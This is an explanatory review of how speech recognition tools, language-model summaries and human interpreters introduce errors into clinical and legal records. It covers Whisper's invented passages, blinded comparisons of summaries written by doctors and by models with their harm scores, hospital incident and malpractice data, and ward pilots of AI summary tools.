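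Errors can also start in the scribe's speech recognition. *Beyond WER* (2026), a test of clinical scribes under noisy conditions, gives the example of intense pain for "the last two hours" becoming "the last two days", which could make an urgent case look less urgent. Only one word is wrong, so the word error rate would barely change. *WER is Unaware* (2025) describes an alternative closer to the interpreting studies. A language model compares the transcript with the correct text and grades errors on three levels, according to whether a clinician would understand the case differently or make a different decision.

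### Invented passages in transcripts

Speech recognition models sometimes add whole sentences that nobody spoke. The best-known evidence concerns OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, ran 13,140 short recordings through it in April and May 2023. The speakers were retelling stories, describing pictures or talking about their lives in research interviews. Some had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

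Whisper invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. That was probably an undercount, because the researchers looked for passages that changed when they ran the same recording twice and would have missed any that stayed the same. The recordings averaged ten seconds, so at the same rate, a ten-minute conversation split into ten-second pieces would contain nearly one invented passage on average. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) counted whole conversations and found inventions in four of 16 transcripts. When one interviewee was talking about her mother's death, Whisper added a sentence about "my wife, whom I loved so much".

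Koenecke and colleagues sorted the inventions by the harm they might do. Across both runs, 38% of the 312 transcripts with invented text fell into at least one of three categories:

- violence, sexual content or stereotypes (19%)
- false associations, such as invented names, relationships or health conditions (13%)
- false authority, such as thanking viewers or directing them to a website (8%)

In one transcript, a speaker who had mentioned a viral illness appeared to have taken "hyperactivated antibiotics".

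The 38% is not comparable with the shares of interpreter errors that could have affected care, because Koenecke and colleagues classified the content of the invented text and the recordings were not medical visits. "Thank you for watching!" counts as a harm under false authority, but a doctor who found it in a note would probably recognize it as a glitch. An invented diagnosis or medicine is much easier to believe, so the second category is the most dangerous for a clinic, even though the first is larger.

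Invented text appeared in the transcripts of 1.7% of recordings of speakers with aphasia, compared with 1.2% for the other speakers. Those with aphasia also paused more, and invented text was more likely when a larger share of the recording was silence or background noise. The same problem could affect other people who speak haltingly, including those using a second language.

Whisper improved quickly. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 recordings in December 2023, they found inventions in only 12. Some would have disappeared by chance, since the inventions varied from run to run. But the two earlier runs had averaged 156, so most of the fall must have been real. Recognition services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies produced no comparable inventions on the same recordings. That comparison was somewhat biased against Whisper, because the researchers had chosen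 the recordings because Whisper failed on them and did not look for ones on which the other services failed.

A follow-up by Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, found invented text in at least 0.9% of Whisper's transcripts and in none from the five other services. Of the 56 confirmed cases, 53 involved speakers with aphasia. The transcripts date from October 2023, before the improvement. Mei and colleagues also cite press reports that a medical scribe built on Whisper had transcribed more than seven million visits.

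Developers have since modified Whisper to reduce the problem. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a version that produced no harmful inventions on the recordings from the original study, though it repeated itself on ten of them. The standard model still invents text. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues gave clips with no speech to a large version of Whisper, which wrote text for 87% of them. Adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran reduced this to 27%. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), Whisper is still widely used, and developers have trained other recognition models on its transcripts, which could pass the fault on.

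Koenecke and colleagues thought the problem was specific to OpenAI, but later tests have found it in other developers' models. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about recognizing whispered speech and not about OpenAI's Whisper, three such models wrote text for 25% to 29% of files that contained only noise. These rates don't apply to a whole visit, because people talk for most of it. But visits have gaps, such as when a doctor listens to a patient's chest, and a sentence invented during one could end up in the note as something the patient said.

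## Blinded comparisons of clinical summaries by doctors and models

A medical note can be wrong even when every word was interpreted correctly, because its writer has to choose what to include. Doctors omit information from their summaries and sometimes record things that never happened, so a model's error count means little without a doctor's for comparison. Several research teams have asked physicians to judge summaries by doctors and models without telling them which were which.

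*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) grades harm in the most detail. The researchers randomly chose 100 stays of three to six days on the medical wards of the University of California, San Francisco. They gave GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, all the notes from each stay except the discharge summary, and had it write its own account of why the patient came in and what happened.

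Fourteen hospitalists, doctors who specialize in caring for hospital inpatients, checked both versions against the notes, with two doctors reviewing each stay. Eight other physicians, from primary care or nursing facilities, which usually receive discharge summaries, rated the quality of both versions but did not check them against the notes.

### Errors in 100 discharge summaries

The hospitalists sorted errors into inaccuracies, omissions and hallucinations, and used "hallucination" for doctors' errors as well as the model's. A related study, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), classes an error as an inaccuracy if the summary misstates information that is correct in the notes, and as a hallucination if the notes contain nothing on the point.

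| | Doctors, errors per summary | Model, errors per summary | Doctors, mean harm per error | Model, mean harm per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracies | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Omissions | 0.86 | 1.75 | 1.74 | 1.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.31 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All errors | 1.82 | 2.91 | 1.34 | 1.35 |

The model's summaries left out about twice as much as the doctors' did. The doctors' summaries had a slightly higher rate of hallucination, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

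Some of the doctors' unsupported statements may have been true. A doctor who treated the patient might remember a conversation that nobody wrote down and mention it in the summary, and a reviewer with only the notes would have to call it a hallucination. The model had no such memories, so its unsupported statements were probably false more often than the doctors', even though the reviewers gave both the same average harm score.

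### The 0–7 harm scale

The hospitalists scored each error, and each summary as a whole, for the harm it could do. They used an AHRQ scale designed for harm that patients had actually suffered, reworded to cover potential harm.

| Score | Potential for |
|---|---|
| 0 | No harm |
| 1 | Distress or inconvenience, such as brief anxiety or mild discomfort |
| 2 | Additional treatment |
| 3 | Temporary injury, physical or psychological |
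| 4 | Permanent harm, including a greater susceptibility to disease |
| 5 | Lifelong injury or disfigurement |
| 6 | Severe permanent harm |
| 7 | Death |

In the emergency-department study, which had no summaries by doctors, a physician applied the same scale to GPT-4's errors. Leaving out the measured pressure in a patient's eye scored 4. Attributing a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine, scored 6. The hospital had removed that part of the note to protect the patient's identity, and GPT-4 filled it in incorrectly.

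The scale improves on a yes-or-no judgement, but it doesn't account for how likely the harm is. An omitted penicillin allergy could kill, which would make it a 7, but in most cases the next doctor will ask the patient or find the allergy elsewhere in the record, so one rater might score the worst possible outcome while another scores the probable one. Levels 4 and 5 also overlap, because the full definitions of both include lifelong injury.

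### Equal harm per error, unequal harm per summary

The model's summaries as a whole scored 0.84 for potential harm and the doctors' scored 0.36, a statistically significant difference, although the model's average error was no more harmful than a doctor's.

The model made more errors than the doctors. Multiplying errors per summary by harm per error gives about 3.9 points for the model and 2.4 for the doctors. This arithmetic is rough, because it treats two inconveniences as equal to one course of additional treatment, but it shows that omissions account for 1.4 of the 1.5 points between them. Neither harm per error nor the share of an interpreter's errors that are consequential measures a patient's total risk, which also depends on the number of errors.

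Both overall scores were below 1, the level of inconvenience. Serious errors were rare. Six of the model's errors and five of the doctors' scored 4 or more. Ten of these 11 errors were omissions, the other was an inaccuracy, and none was a hallucination. Only one summary, written by the model, scored 4 or more as a whole. Averaging the scores may have hidden the other serious errors if one hospitalist noticed them and the other did not.

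Of 400 verdicts, 195 favoured the doctor's summary, 143 favoured the model's and 62 were ties. Williams, Subramanian and colleagues conclude that reviewers liked the two kinds of summary equally, but their statistical test (chi-squared 5.2, p = 0.27) appears to compare hospitalists, primary care doctors and nursing-facility doctors with one another. It found no significant difference between the three groups' preferences, and did not test whether 195 is reliably more than 143. If all the verdicts were independent, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. They were not independent, because each stay received four verdicts, but a modest preference for the doctors' summaries still seems more likely than none.

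The preference for the doctor's version was also strongest among the hospitalists, who had read the notes and chose it 104 times, against 64 for the model's. Nursing-facility doctors, who had only the summaries, split 52 to 51 and found the model's more concise and coherent. They may have had good reason to like a shorter text, but they could not see what it left out.

### Poisoning cases in Hubei

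Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, found a very similar pattern with newer models and in another language. They used 256 cases of acute poisoning at Taihe Hospital in Hubei, China. The document was the record of a senior physician's first ward round, which demands more judgement than a plain summary because it sets out the diagnosis, the alternatives, the treatment plan and the outlook.

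GPT-5.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each wrote a record for every patient from the earlier notes by junior and attending doctors. Three senior emergency physicians compared the models' records and the original ones with those notes, without knowing who or what had written each record, and rated harm on the 0–7 scale.

| | Physicians | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per record | 1.38 | 2.31 | 2.56 |
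| Inaccuracies per record | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Omissions per record | 0.68 | 1.45 | 1.62 |
| Fabrications per record | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Mean harm per error | 1.32 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| Mean harm of the whole record (standard deviation) | 0.45 (0.72) | 0.71 (0.88) | 0.82 (0.95) |
| Records scoring 4 or more for harm | 2 | 5 | 8 |

"Fabrication" here covers statements that the notes contradict and statements with no basis in the notes, so it is slightly broader than "hallucination" in the San Francisco study. Physicians fabricated about as often as the models. In one case they recorded blood-pressure medicines that the patient had never been given. Their inaccuracies included copying "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs) as "pericardial effusion" (fluid around the heart) and writing milligrams instead of grams.

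A patient with depression had been admitted with poisoning. DeepSeek attributed a scratch on the patient's arm to a skin condition that was not in the notes, which could lead a reader to overlook possible self-harm.

The paper concludes that the three groups did not differ in mean harm and that the models produced significantly more high-harm records. Neither conclusion follows from the printed figures.

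The test for a difference in means compares how far apart the group averages are with how much the scores vary inside each group:

F = variation between groups / variation within groups

The paper reports an F of 0.97, but its printed means and standard deviations give 9.24 / 0.73, or about 12.6. If the groups were alike, F would usually be near 1, and with this many records it would exceed 3 only about 5% of the time, so 12.6 is strong evidence of a difference. The models' records were more harmful on average, as in San Francisco.

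Of the 15 high-harm records, two were the physicians', eight were DeepSeek's and five were the third group's, where an even split would be five each. A chi-squared test on these counts gives about 3.7, below the significance threshold of about 6, whereas the paper reports 7.8. Comparing only DeepSeek's eight with the physicians' two also falls just short of significance. A fourfold difference in severe errors would matter a great deal if it were real, but ten records are too few to establish it.

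These recalculations treat the records as independent, as the paper's tests did, although each patient contributed three records. Zhu and colleagues may have run the tests correctly but misprinted the figures. A copying mistake seems likely, because the paper gives the same F value, 38.92, for omissions and for overall quality, while the omission figures imply about 55. With either value, the models clearly left out more.

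The reviewers also rated quality out of 25. DeepSeek scored highest at 24.14, followed by the physicians at 23.86 and GPT-5.1 at 23.30. DeepSeek did especially well at listing alternative diagnoses and assessing prognosis. Despite its top quality score, it also made the most errors and had the most high-harm records.

### Which summaries reviewers trusted

The same gap between quality and safety appears in a Dutch study, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026). It covered 292 patients who left a hospital in Groningen during one week of April 2025. GPT-4o, running inside the hospital's record system, wrote a summary for each patient. Two clinicians from a pool of eight then compared each one with the doctor's summary, without knowing which was which.

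The doctors' and the model's summaries both had a median total score of 14 out of 15. The doctors' summaries were more complete and the model's were more concise, with no significant difference in correctness. The reviewers also said whether they would trust each summary for routine clinical use.

| | Doctors' summaries | Model's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers trusted it | 279 (95.5%) | 249 (85.3%) |
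| Only one trusted it | 13 (4.5%) | 34 (11.6%) |
| Neither trusted it | 0 | 9 (3.1%) |

At least one reviewer distrusted 43 of the model's summaries, compared with 13 of the doctors', although the total scores were the same. Style may explain part of this difference. Clinicians in the same group's earlier work could usually recognize a model's summary, and some of these reviewers may have marked summaries down for that reason. But twenty of the model's summaries also had serious gaps, scoring 2 or less out of 5 for completeness. Ten of those lacked the course of the illness and nine lacked the plan for managing it.

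Mehri and colleagues report that reviewers identified no hallucinations. This is weak evidence, because the reviewers could not see the patients' records. An invented but plausible blood test would look like a real one, and if it were missing from the doctor's version, a reviewer might conclude that the doctor had forgotten it. The reviewers could catch some omissions by comparing the two versions, but they could not detect anything missing from both.

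### Major and minor errors in consultation notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, searched much more thoroughly for both kinds of error. They had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock primary-care consultations, using 18 combinations of prompts and procedures with 25 consultations each. Two doctors checked every sentence of the notes and transcripts, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, and minor otherwise.

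| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 in the notes (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts (3.45%) |
| Major | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The notes contained nine times as many omissions as hallucinations. The ratio between the two percentages in the first row is only 2.3 because they have different denominators.

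Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm. This is true of individual errors, since a hallucination was more than twice as likely to be major, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. Substitutions and omissions by interpreters in the California clinic showed the same pattern.

The totals combine results from good and bad prompts. One procedure, which had the model first break the transcript into a list of facts, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. The 450 notes also seem to include 25 that clinicians wrote for comparison. The clinicians' notes had fewer omissions but slightly more hallucinations than the model's, and these differences were in the same direction as those in San Francisco and Hubei.

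One revised prompt reduced major omissions from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1, compared with an earlier version. It required the model to include every important negative finding, keep quantities, always record whether the patient had drug allergies, and write "unknown" if the transcript did not mention something. Without the "unknown" option, a model required to fill in the allergy line might invent an answer.

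In another series of prompts, major omissions fell from 61 to zero. This probably overstates the improvement, because the team tested its changes on the same 25 consultations each time, and the final prompt may suit those better than new ones. Even without that problem, finding no major omissions in 25 notes is compatible with a prompt that produces them in about one note in ten. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which develops software of this kind.

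### Inventing and leaving out

In three of the four studies that counted errors by type, the models made far more omissions than hallucinations. In the fourth, the emergency-department study by Williams, Bains and colleagues, the two were about equally common, with hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries and omissions in 47%. The table gives errors per document for the other three.

| Study | Writer | Hallucinations or fabrications | Omissions |
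|---|---|---|---|
| Williams, Subramanian and colleagues | Doctors | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Williams, Subramanian and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.23 | 1.75 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Doctors | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 0.24 | 1.45 |
| Zhu and colleagues | DeepSeek | 0.26 | 1.62 |
| Asgari and colleagues | Mostly GPT-4 | 0.42 | 3.80 |

Doctors also left out more than they invented, but by a smaller margin, so the models' weakness compared with doctors was omission. Physicians who tried AI summaries on live wards likewise flagged omissions in 25% of them and hallucinations in 2%, according to TechTarget.

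The studies disagree about whether a single omission or a single hallucination is worse. In the San Francisco study, the average omission scored well above the average hallucination for severity, while in Asgari's notes an omission was much less likely than a hallucination to be major. The most likely explanation is that the reviewers looked for omissions differently. Asgari's doctors checked off every relevant sentence of the transcript and recorded nearly four omissions per note, most of them minor. The San Francisco hospitalists had several days of notes to read and probably wrote down only the gaps that seemed important. Counting trivial omissions lowers their average severity but doesn't change the number of serious ones, and in both studies serious omissions outnumbered serious hallucinations.

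Published hallucination rates vary for a similar reason. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarization, cites rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest is Asgari's, which is the share of sentences that contained a hallucination. Those 191 sentences average 0.42 per note, so as many as 42% of the notes could have contained a hallucination. That would match the share in the emergency-department study, even though the two published rates differ by a factor of about thirty. Roughly a third of the hallucinations in the emergency-department summaries were guesses at words that the hospital had removed for privacy, which would not happen with complete notes.

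*Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* is an exception to this pattern, reporting more hallucinations in AI summaries than in human ones. The summaries were meant to capture what mattered to the patient personally, and a model may be more likely to guess at a patient's feelings and values than at a blood pressure reading.

Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, found that GPT-4o wrote more complete summaries than doctors when condensing an emergency patient's history and complaint into one sentence. Physicians who did not know the source rated the model's sentences 3.69 out of 5 for completeness and 4.18 for accuracy, compared with 3.25 and 3.40 for the doctors' sentences. The doctors' scores may be too low, because they had met the patient and the reviewers had only notes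 from an earlier hospital stay to check against. A doctor could also leave a detail for the second sentence, which the reviewers never saw. Still, the result suggests that models do not leave out more than doctors in every kind of summary.

Length may explain some of the difference, since shorter summaries have less room for detail. In Groningen, the model's summaries averaged 124 words and the doctors' 204. Asking the model for longer summaries would probably recover some of the missing information, though a busy reader might then overlook it. Praise for brevity should therefore not count as evidence of safety. A Stony Brook University study, covered by Newsday in *Study: AI could make docs' work easier and better* (2026), found AI's care plans for patients leaving hospital "much simpler, more concise" than doctors' plans. Conciseness was also the models' strength in San Francisco.

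Omissions are also harder to catch. A doctor reading a draft may notice a rheumatology appointment that nobody arranged, but nothing on the page shows that one is missing. *OmitEHR* (2026) tested software that searches the record for facts a summary has left out. The software proposed ten possible omissions for each of 25 model-written summaries of hospital stays, and two clinicians judged them separately. Both clinicians confirmed an average of 2.8 omissions per summary, and 24 of the 25 summaries had at least one that both confirmed. When a language model proposed the candidates instead, both clinicians confirmed an average of only 0.7 per summary. The number of omissions reviewers find therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly someone searches for them, so the San Francisco figures could be too low for both the doctors and the model.

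The clinicians disagreed about 70 of the software's 250 candidates (28%), so even specialists reading the same record often differ over what a summary should have included.

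## Harm recorded in hospital practice

The people who graded errors in the studies so far had to predict harm because nobody tracked what happened to the patients. Hospitals and insurers record actual injuries. Their records leave little doubt that language barriers hurt people, but they rarely include the wording of the error.

### Incident reports

*Language proficiency and adverse events in US hospitals*, a 2007 pilot study by Divi, Koss and colleagues, compared 1,083 incident reports from six American hospitals, 251 about patients with limited English and 832 about English speakers. Among the reports with enough detail to judge, 49.1% of those about patients with limited English involved physical harm, compared with 29.5% of those about English speakers. The harm was also at least moderate in 46.8% of the harmful incidents involving patients with limited English, compared with 24.4% of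 those involving English speakers.

These are shares of reported incidents, so they have the same weakness as the share of an interpreter's errors that are consequential. The hospitals could not say how many patients they had treated in each group, so nobody can calculate how often either group was harmed. Patients with limited English may well have been harmed more often. But staff may also have reported fewer of the harmless incidents involving them, for example because these patients find it harder to tell staff when they notice a wrong tablet. That would raise the harmful share even if no more patients were harmed.

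One hospital also supplied 157 of the 251 limited-English reports but only 161 of the 832 others. If its staff recorded harm more readily than staff elsewhere, the gap between the two groups would look larger than it was. Divi and colleagues allowed for differences between hospitals in their significance tests, but not in the percentages.

Communication failures played a part in 52.4% of the limited-English incidents and 35.9% of the others. One type of failure, "questionable advice/interpretation", accounted for 11.2% and 3.5% respectively. This category covers instructions that one member of staff gave another, not interpreting errors. The hospitals seldom recorded whether an interpreter was present, so we cannot tell from the reports whether an interpreter made a mistake or was absent.

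More recent reports from Pennsylvania suggest that the lack of a certified interpreter is the more common problem. Sanchez (2025), in *The Impact of Language Barriers on Patient Safety in Pennsylvania*, reviewed 336 reports from 2024. Of these, 277 involved a problem with interpreting, and in 158 of those, staff had no certified interpreter available. Nepali speakers accounted for 38 of the 158. Only 22 reports concerned translated documents, and in seven of those the translation was wrong or incomplete. Of the 95 reports that described an effect on the patient, 53 involved missed or delayed care.

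The number of reports is a poor guide to the number of injuries. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority had found 232 events of this kind in the six years to May 2010, or about 39 a year. The true rate of such events in Pennsylvania's hospitals is unlikely to have risen nearly ninefold since then, so most of the increase probably comes from better reporting or a wider search.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by starting with a group of patients and looking for harm in all of them. One such comparison found that children in hospital were twice as likely to be harmed by their care if their parents had limited English, according to *What the new U.S. civil rights language access report means for healthcare* in Becker's Hospital Review.

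*Association Between Language Use and ICU Transfer and Serious Adverse Events* found no such link in a narrower group. The study covered 2,783 calls to rapid-response teams, which treat children whose condition suddenly worsens on the ward. Adverse events followed 9% of calls for patients who used a language other than English and 7% of calls for English speakers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the study was only large enough to detect a gap of about four percentage points or more, so it cannot rule out a smaller one.

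### Malpractice claims

Quan and Lynch (2010) examined 1,373 malpractice claims for the National Health Law Program's *The High Costs of Language Barriers in Medical Malpractice*. They traced 35 of them (2.5%) to inadequate interpreting, according to Gonzales in *Medical interpreters in short supply as health coverage grows*. The injuries included deaths and brain damage. These claims came from four states and cost one insurer about $5.1 million, more than half of it in legal fees, according to Urology Times' *Adequate translation services crucial; here's why*.

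As in Pennsylvania, the usual problem was the lack of a qualified interpreter. *Navigating informed consent with a language barrier*, a guide from the malpractice insurer MICA, reports that 91% of claims lacked a competent interpreter. In one of them, a nine-year-old patient and her 16-year-old brother interpreted between a physician and their parents. The physician said he had told the parents to bring the girl back if she got worse, but the written instructions were in English. The insurer settled for $200,000. Without a recording, nobody can tell whether the children left the warning out, garbled it or never heard it.

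Claims also miss most undisputed injuries. *Medical Interpreting Services for Refugees in Canada* points out that patients with both a language barrier and insecure immigration status are less likely to sue. Others never learn that they have grounds to sue. For example, a mother who gives her child too little antibiotic because an interpreter got the dose wrong may think the infection was just hard to treat.

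*The Role of Language Barriers in Medical Liability Claims*, by the New York insurer MLMIC, reports that claims involving a language barrier lead to payment more often than other claims. These claims may be harder to defend, or perhaps patients who face a language barrier bring a claim only when it is strong.

### The word *intoxicado*

The best-known injury linked to a single mistranslated word is that of Willie Ramirez, an 18-year-old baseball player who lost consciousness in 1980 and was taken to a hospital in South Florida. His family described him as *intoxicado*, which means sick from something he had eaten or drunk, as the health-law firm Nelson Hardiman explains. The word was translated for the doctors as "intoxicated". They treated him for a drug overdose when he was bleeding in the brain, and he became quadriplegic.

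Under the 2003 categories this would be false fluency, like *embarazada*, and any rater would probably have judged it consequential. But the mistranslation was only part of the cause. The family's guess was also wrong, so an accurate interpreter would have pointed the doctors towards food poisoning, not a brain haemorrhage. Still, food poisoning is a much less convincing explanation for a healthy teenager's coma than an overdose, so the doctors might have kept looking. How much of his disability they could have prevented depends on when they would have found the bleeding, and no rater could work that out from the sentence alone.

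### AI summaries on a working ward

Most of the evidence on language models in hospital practice concerns summaries. François Grolleau, April Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested MedAgentBrief, a tool built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for ten weeks in 2025. Every night it drafted a summary for each patient on a 24-bed unit, and the unit's 11 physicians could use the draft, edit it or ignore it. They used the AI text, with edits, in 219 of 384 discharges (57%).

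The physicians gave feedback on 100 drafts. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They also rated the harm each draft could have done if it had gone out unedited:

| Physicians' rating | Drafts |
|---|---|
| No potential for harm | 88 |
| Mild harm, unlikely | 9 |
| Mild harm, likely or extremely likely | 2 |
| Moderate harm, likely | 1 |

These figures come from *MedAgentBrief*, a conference abstract on the pilot. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) gives 21 drafts with potential for mild harm instead of 11, but that would bring the total to 110.

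The ratings are reassuring, but they are physicians' predictions of the harm an unedited draft could have caused. The published results do not include what happened to the patients. The scale did cover the likelihood of harm, unlike the 0–7 scale used in the blinded comparisons.

The pilot's most serious case was an omission, in the only draft rated as likely to cause moderate harm. The draft reported that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but not that the nine-day treatment was already complete or that the oral antibiotics were preventive, for an unrelated condition. A later doctor might have thought that the infection still needed treatment. But independent reviewers decided that the draft posed no risk.

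The 100 drafts were not a random sample either. Physicians commented on 88 of the 219 drafts they used (40%) but only 12 of the 165 they did not use (7%). Some of the 153 unused drafts without comments may have been skipped because the physician was busy or preferred to write alone, but others may have been the worst drafts of the pilot.

The timing of the drafts could explain some of the omissions. The tool wrote them at midnight from physicians' signed notes, so it could not include anything that happened on the morning of discharge. The tool also sometimes helped physicians avoid omissions of their own, a benefit that error counts do not measure. Liang described a draft that drew attention to a patient's anaemia, which was not the reason for the hospital stay but which the patient's regular doctor needed to know about.

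### Errors that users overlook

Doctors can report only the errors they notice. At NYU Langone Health in New York, junior doctors changed a smaller share of the text in AI summaries than in summaries by physicians, yet senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the AI versions. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes the concern that readers trust polished AI text and overlook its mistakes. Users can also misjudge how much time a tool saves. Physicians at Stanford believed that MedAgentBrief saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but computer logs showed a saving of at most three.

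The form doctors use to report problems also affects what they record. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, had ten physicians in San Diego try a summary tool on recent patient records before its release. Some physicians rated a summary positively on the vendor's form and then criticized it in a free-text comment. In comments on 147 summaries, physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinations or other false statements five times. The tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023, which could handle only about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) at once, so it sometimes processed just a few of a patient's notes. Newer models can process far more text, which should prevent some of those omissions.

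One of the five false statements concerned aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. The stenosis was severe according to a cardiology note but moderate according to the summary. The paper's discussion can be read as reversing the two, but the physician's comment is clear. Severe stenosis may require a new valve, while doctors often just monitor moderate stenosis, so a doctor who relied on the summary might have delayed treatment. A rater using the interpreting categories would call this error a substitution.

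Automatic checks find many more unsupported statements than users report. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a Stanford system that lets clinicians ask a language model about a patient's record. The team's software split a sample of ChatEHR's summaries into single facts and looked for each one in the record.

Bodanki and colleagues took a similar approach in an August 2026 preprint on Epic IP Insights, a summary tool built into the record system of a seven-hospital network. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that Bodanki and colleagues' software flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts in 671 summaries. That is about seven of the roughly 60 facts in the average summary, though the headline could give the impression that 12% of summaries contained a hallucination.

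| Tool | Who or what checked | Hallucinations | Inaccuracies | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBrief | Physicians using it | In 2% of drafts | In 20% of drafts | In 25% of drafts |
| ChatEHR | Software | 0.73 per summary | 1.60 per summary | Not counted |
| Epic IP Insights | Software | About 7 per summary | Not given separately | Not counted |

The tools and their tasks differ, so users' oversights cannot explain the whole gap. The software also makes mistakes. Bodanki's software agreed with physicians on 97% of facts, in a test of only five summaries. If every disagreement was a false alarm, the true rate would be closer to 9% than 12%. Software that checks each statement in a summary also cannot detect omissions, the problem physicians reported most often at both Stanford and San Diego.

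Bodanki and colleagues also ran two automatic checks on the Epic tool, neither of which measured harm. In the first, the tool used an average of only 5.8% of a patient's available notes. Its summaries could therefore omit a lot, although the figure is not an omission rate because hospital notes repeat one another so much. In the second, only 38% of summaries kept the same meaning when the tool generated them again, so two doctors who open the same record could read different accounts of it.

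Surveys of users raise a different problem because they count the people who have seen an error, not the notes that contain one. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an outpatient trial, 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen the AI scribe hallucinate, including about medicines and drug allergies. If 1% of notes contained a noticeable hallucination, about 45% of clinicians would have seen at least one after 60 notes each. The survey therefore reveals little about how often notes are wrong.

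A hospital can also stop an error before it reaches a patient, and then no record shows any harm. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system in Taiwan whose model, during testing, sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had documented. The developers tightened the prompts and required nurses to check each note, but still considered the risk unacceptable. The system now displays vital signs directly from the record.

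### The missing record on machine interpreting

There is even less evidence about harm from machine interpreting. Monash Health and St James's Hospital do not appear to have published results from their plans to use translation tools, and there seems to be no public incident report linking a patient's injury to an AI translation. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because errors that neither the patient nor the doctor notices will not be reported. Reported errors would also be hard to trace to a translation app if the incident form had no place to name it, just as the forms in Divi's study had no standard place to record an interpreter's presence.

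### How well the ratings predict harm

Serious injuries are clearly much rarer than errors that raters consider potentially consequential. St James's hired interpreters 9,382 times in one year. If each booking involved about four such errors, as the 2012 American study suggests for professional interpreters, there would be about 37,500 a year. If even one in a hundred caused a serious injury, about 375 patients would be seriously injured, which would be hard to miss even with poor reporting.

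The ratings may still be right. Raters asked whether an error could affect care, and an unnecessary blood test or a missed check-up affects care but would seldom lead to an incident report, let alone a lawsuit. The Ramirez case supports the raters' view that one wrong word can contribute to a catastrophe, but it cannot show how often that happens or whether errors with higher severity scores lead to more injuries.

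In the injury records from Pennsylvania and the malpractice claims, the typical failure was the lack of a qualified interpreter. When a conversation never takes place for this reason, there are no errors to grade, so the ratings mostly leave out this danger.

Researchers could test the ratings directly by recording visits, grading the errors and telephoning the families a few days later. If an interpreter had changed a dose, the caller could ask how much medicine the child was getting and correct the dose if it was wrong. The calls would show which errors had persisted despite the pharmacist, the label and the parent's own doubts, and whether raters had marked those errors as dangerous.

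## Human and machine errors in legal settings

Hospitals rarely keep a record of mistranslated words, but many courts record what witnesses say, and lawyers have good reason to check the record for mistakes. UNSW Sydney's *Lost in translation?* (2026) describes a trial in the Supreme Court of Victoria, Australia, in which more than 200 interpreting errors were found. Lawyers argued that the errors distorted the evidence of an Arabic-speaking witness. The trial continued only after a second interpreter reviewed the reworked transcripts.

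The figure of two hundred errors has no denominator, so it doesn't give an error rate. Six visits in the 2012 emergency-department study would have produced about as many errors, and a witness may testify for days. The count also doesn't show how many of the errors changed the evidence.

### Trained and untrained interpreters in a police interview

In the clinic recordings, each interpreter faced a different conversation. Hale, Goodman-Delahunty and Martschuk avoided this by having 100 people in the Sydney area interpret the same scripted police interview between English and Spanish. *Interpreting in Interrogations and in Court* (Goodman-Delahunty, 2019) describes the design and gives many of the scores.

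Professional actors played the detective and the suspect. The script, adapted from a drug-importation case, had 60 questions and answers and took 25 to 30 minutes. It included deliberate difficulties, such as legal terms and side conversations. About 45% of the participants had formal training in interpreting, and the rest were untrained bilinguals, like the ad hoc interpreters in clinics. The actors did not know which participants had training.

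The researchers scored seven criteria. Accuracy of content counted for only 30% of the total. Style and preserving the detective's attempts to build rapport counted for 15% each. Correct procedure, legal terminology, management of the conversation and command of both languages counted for 10% each.

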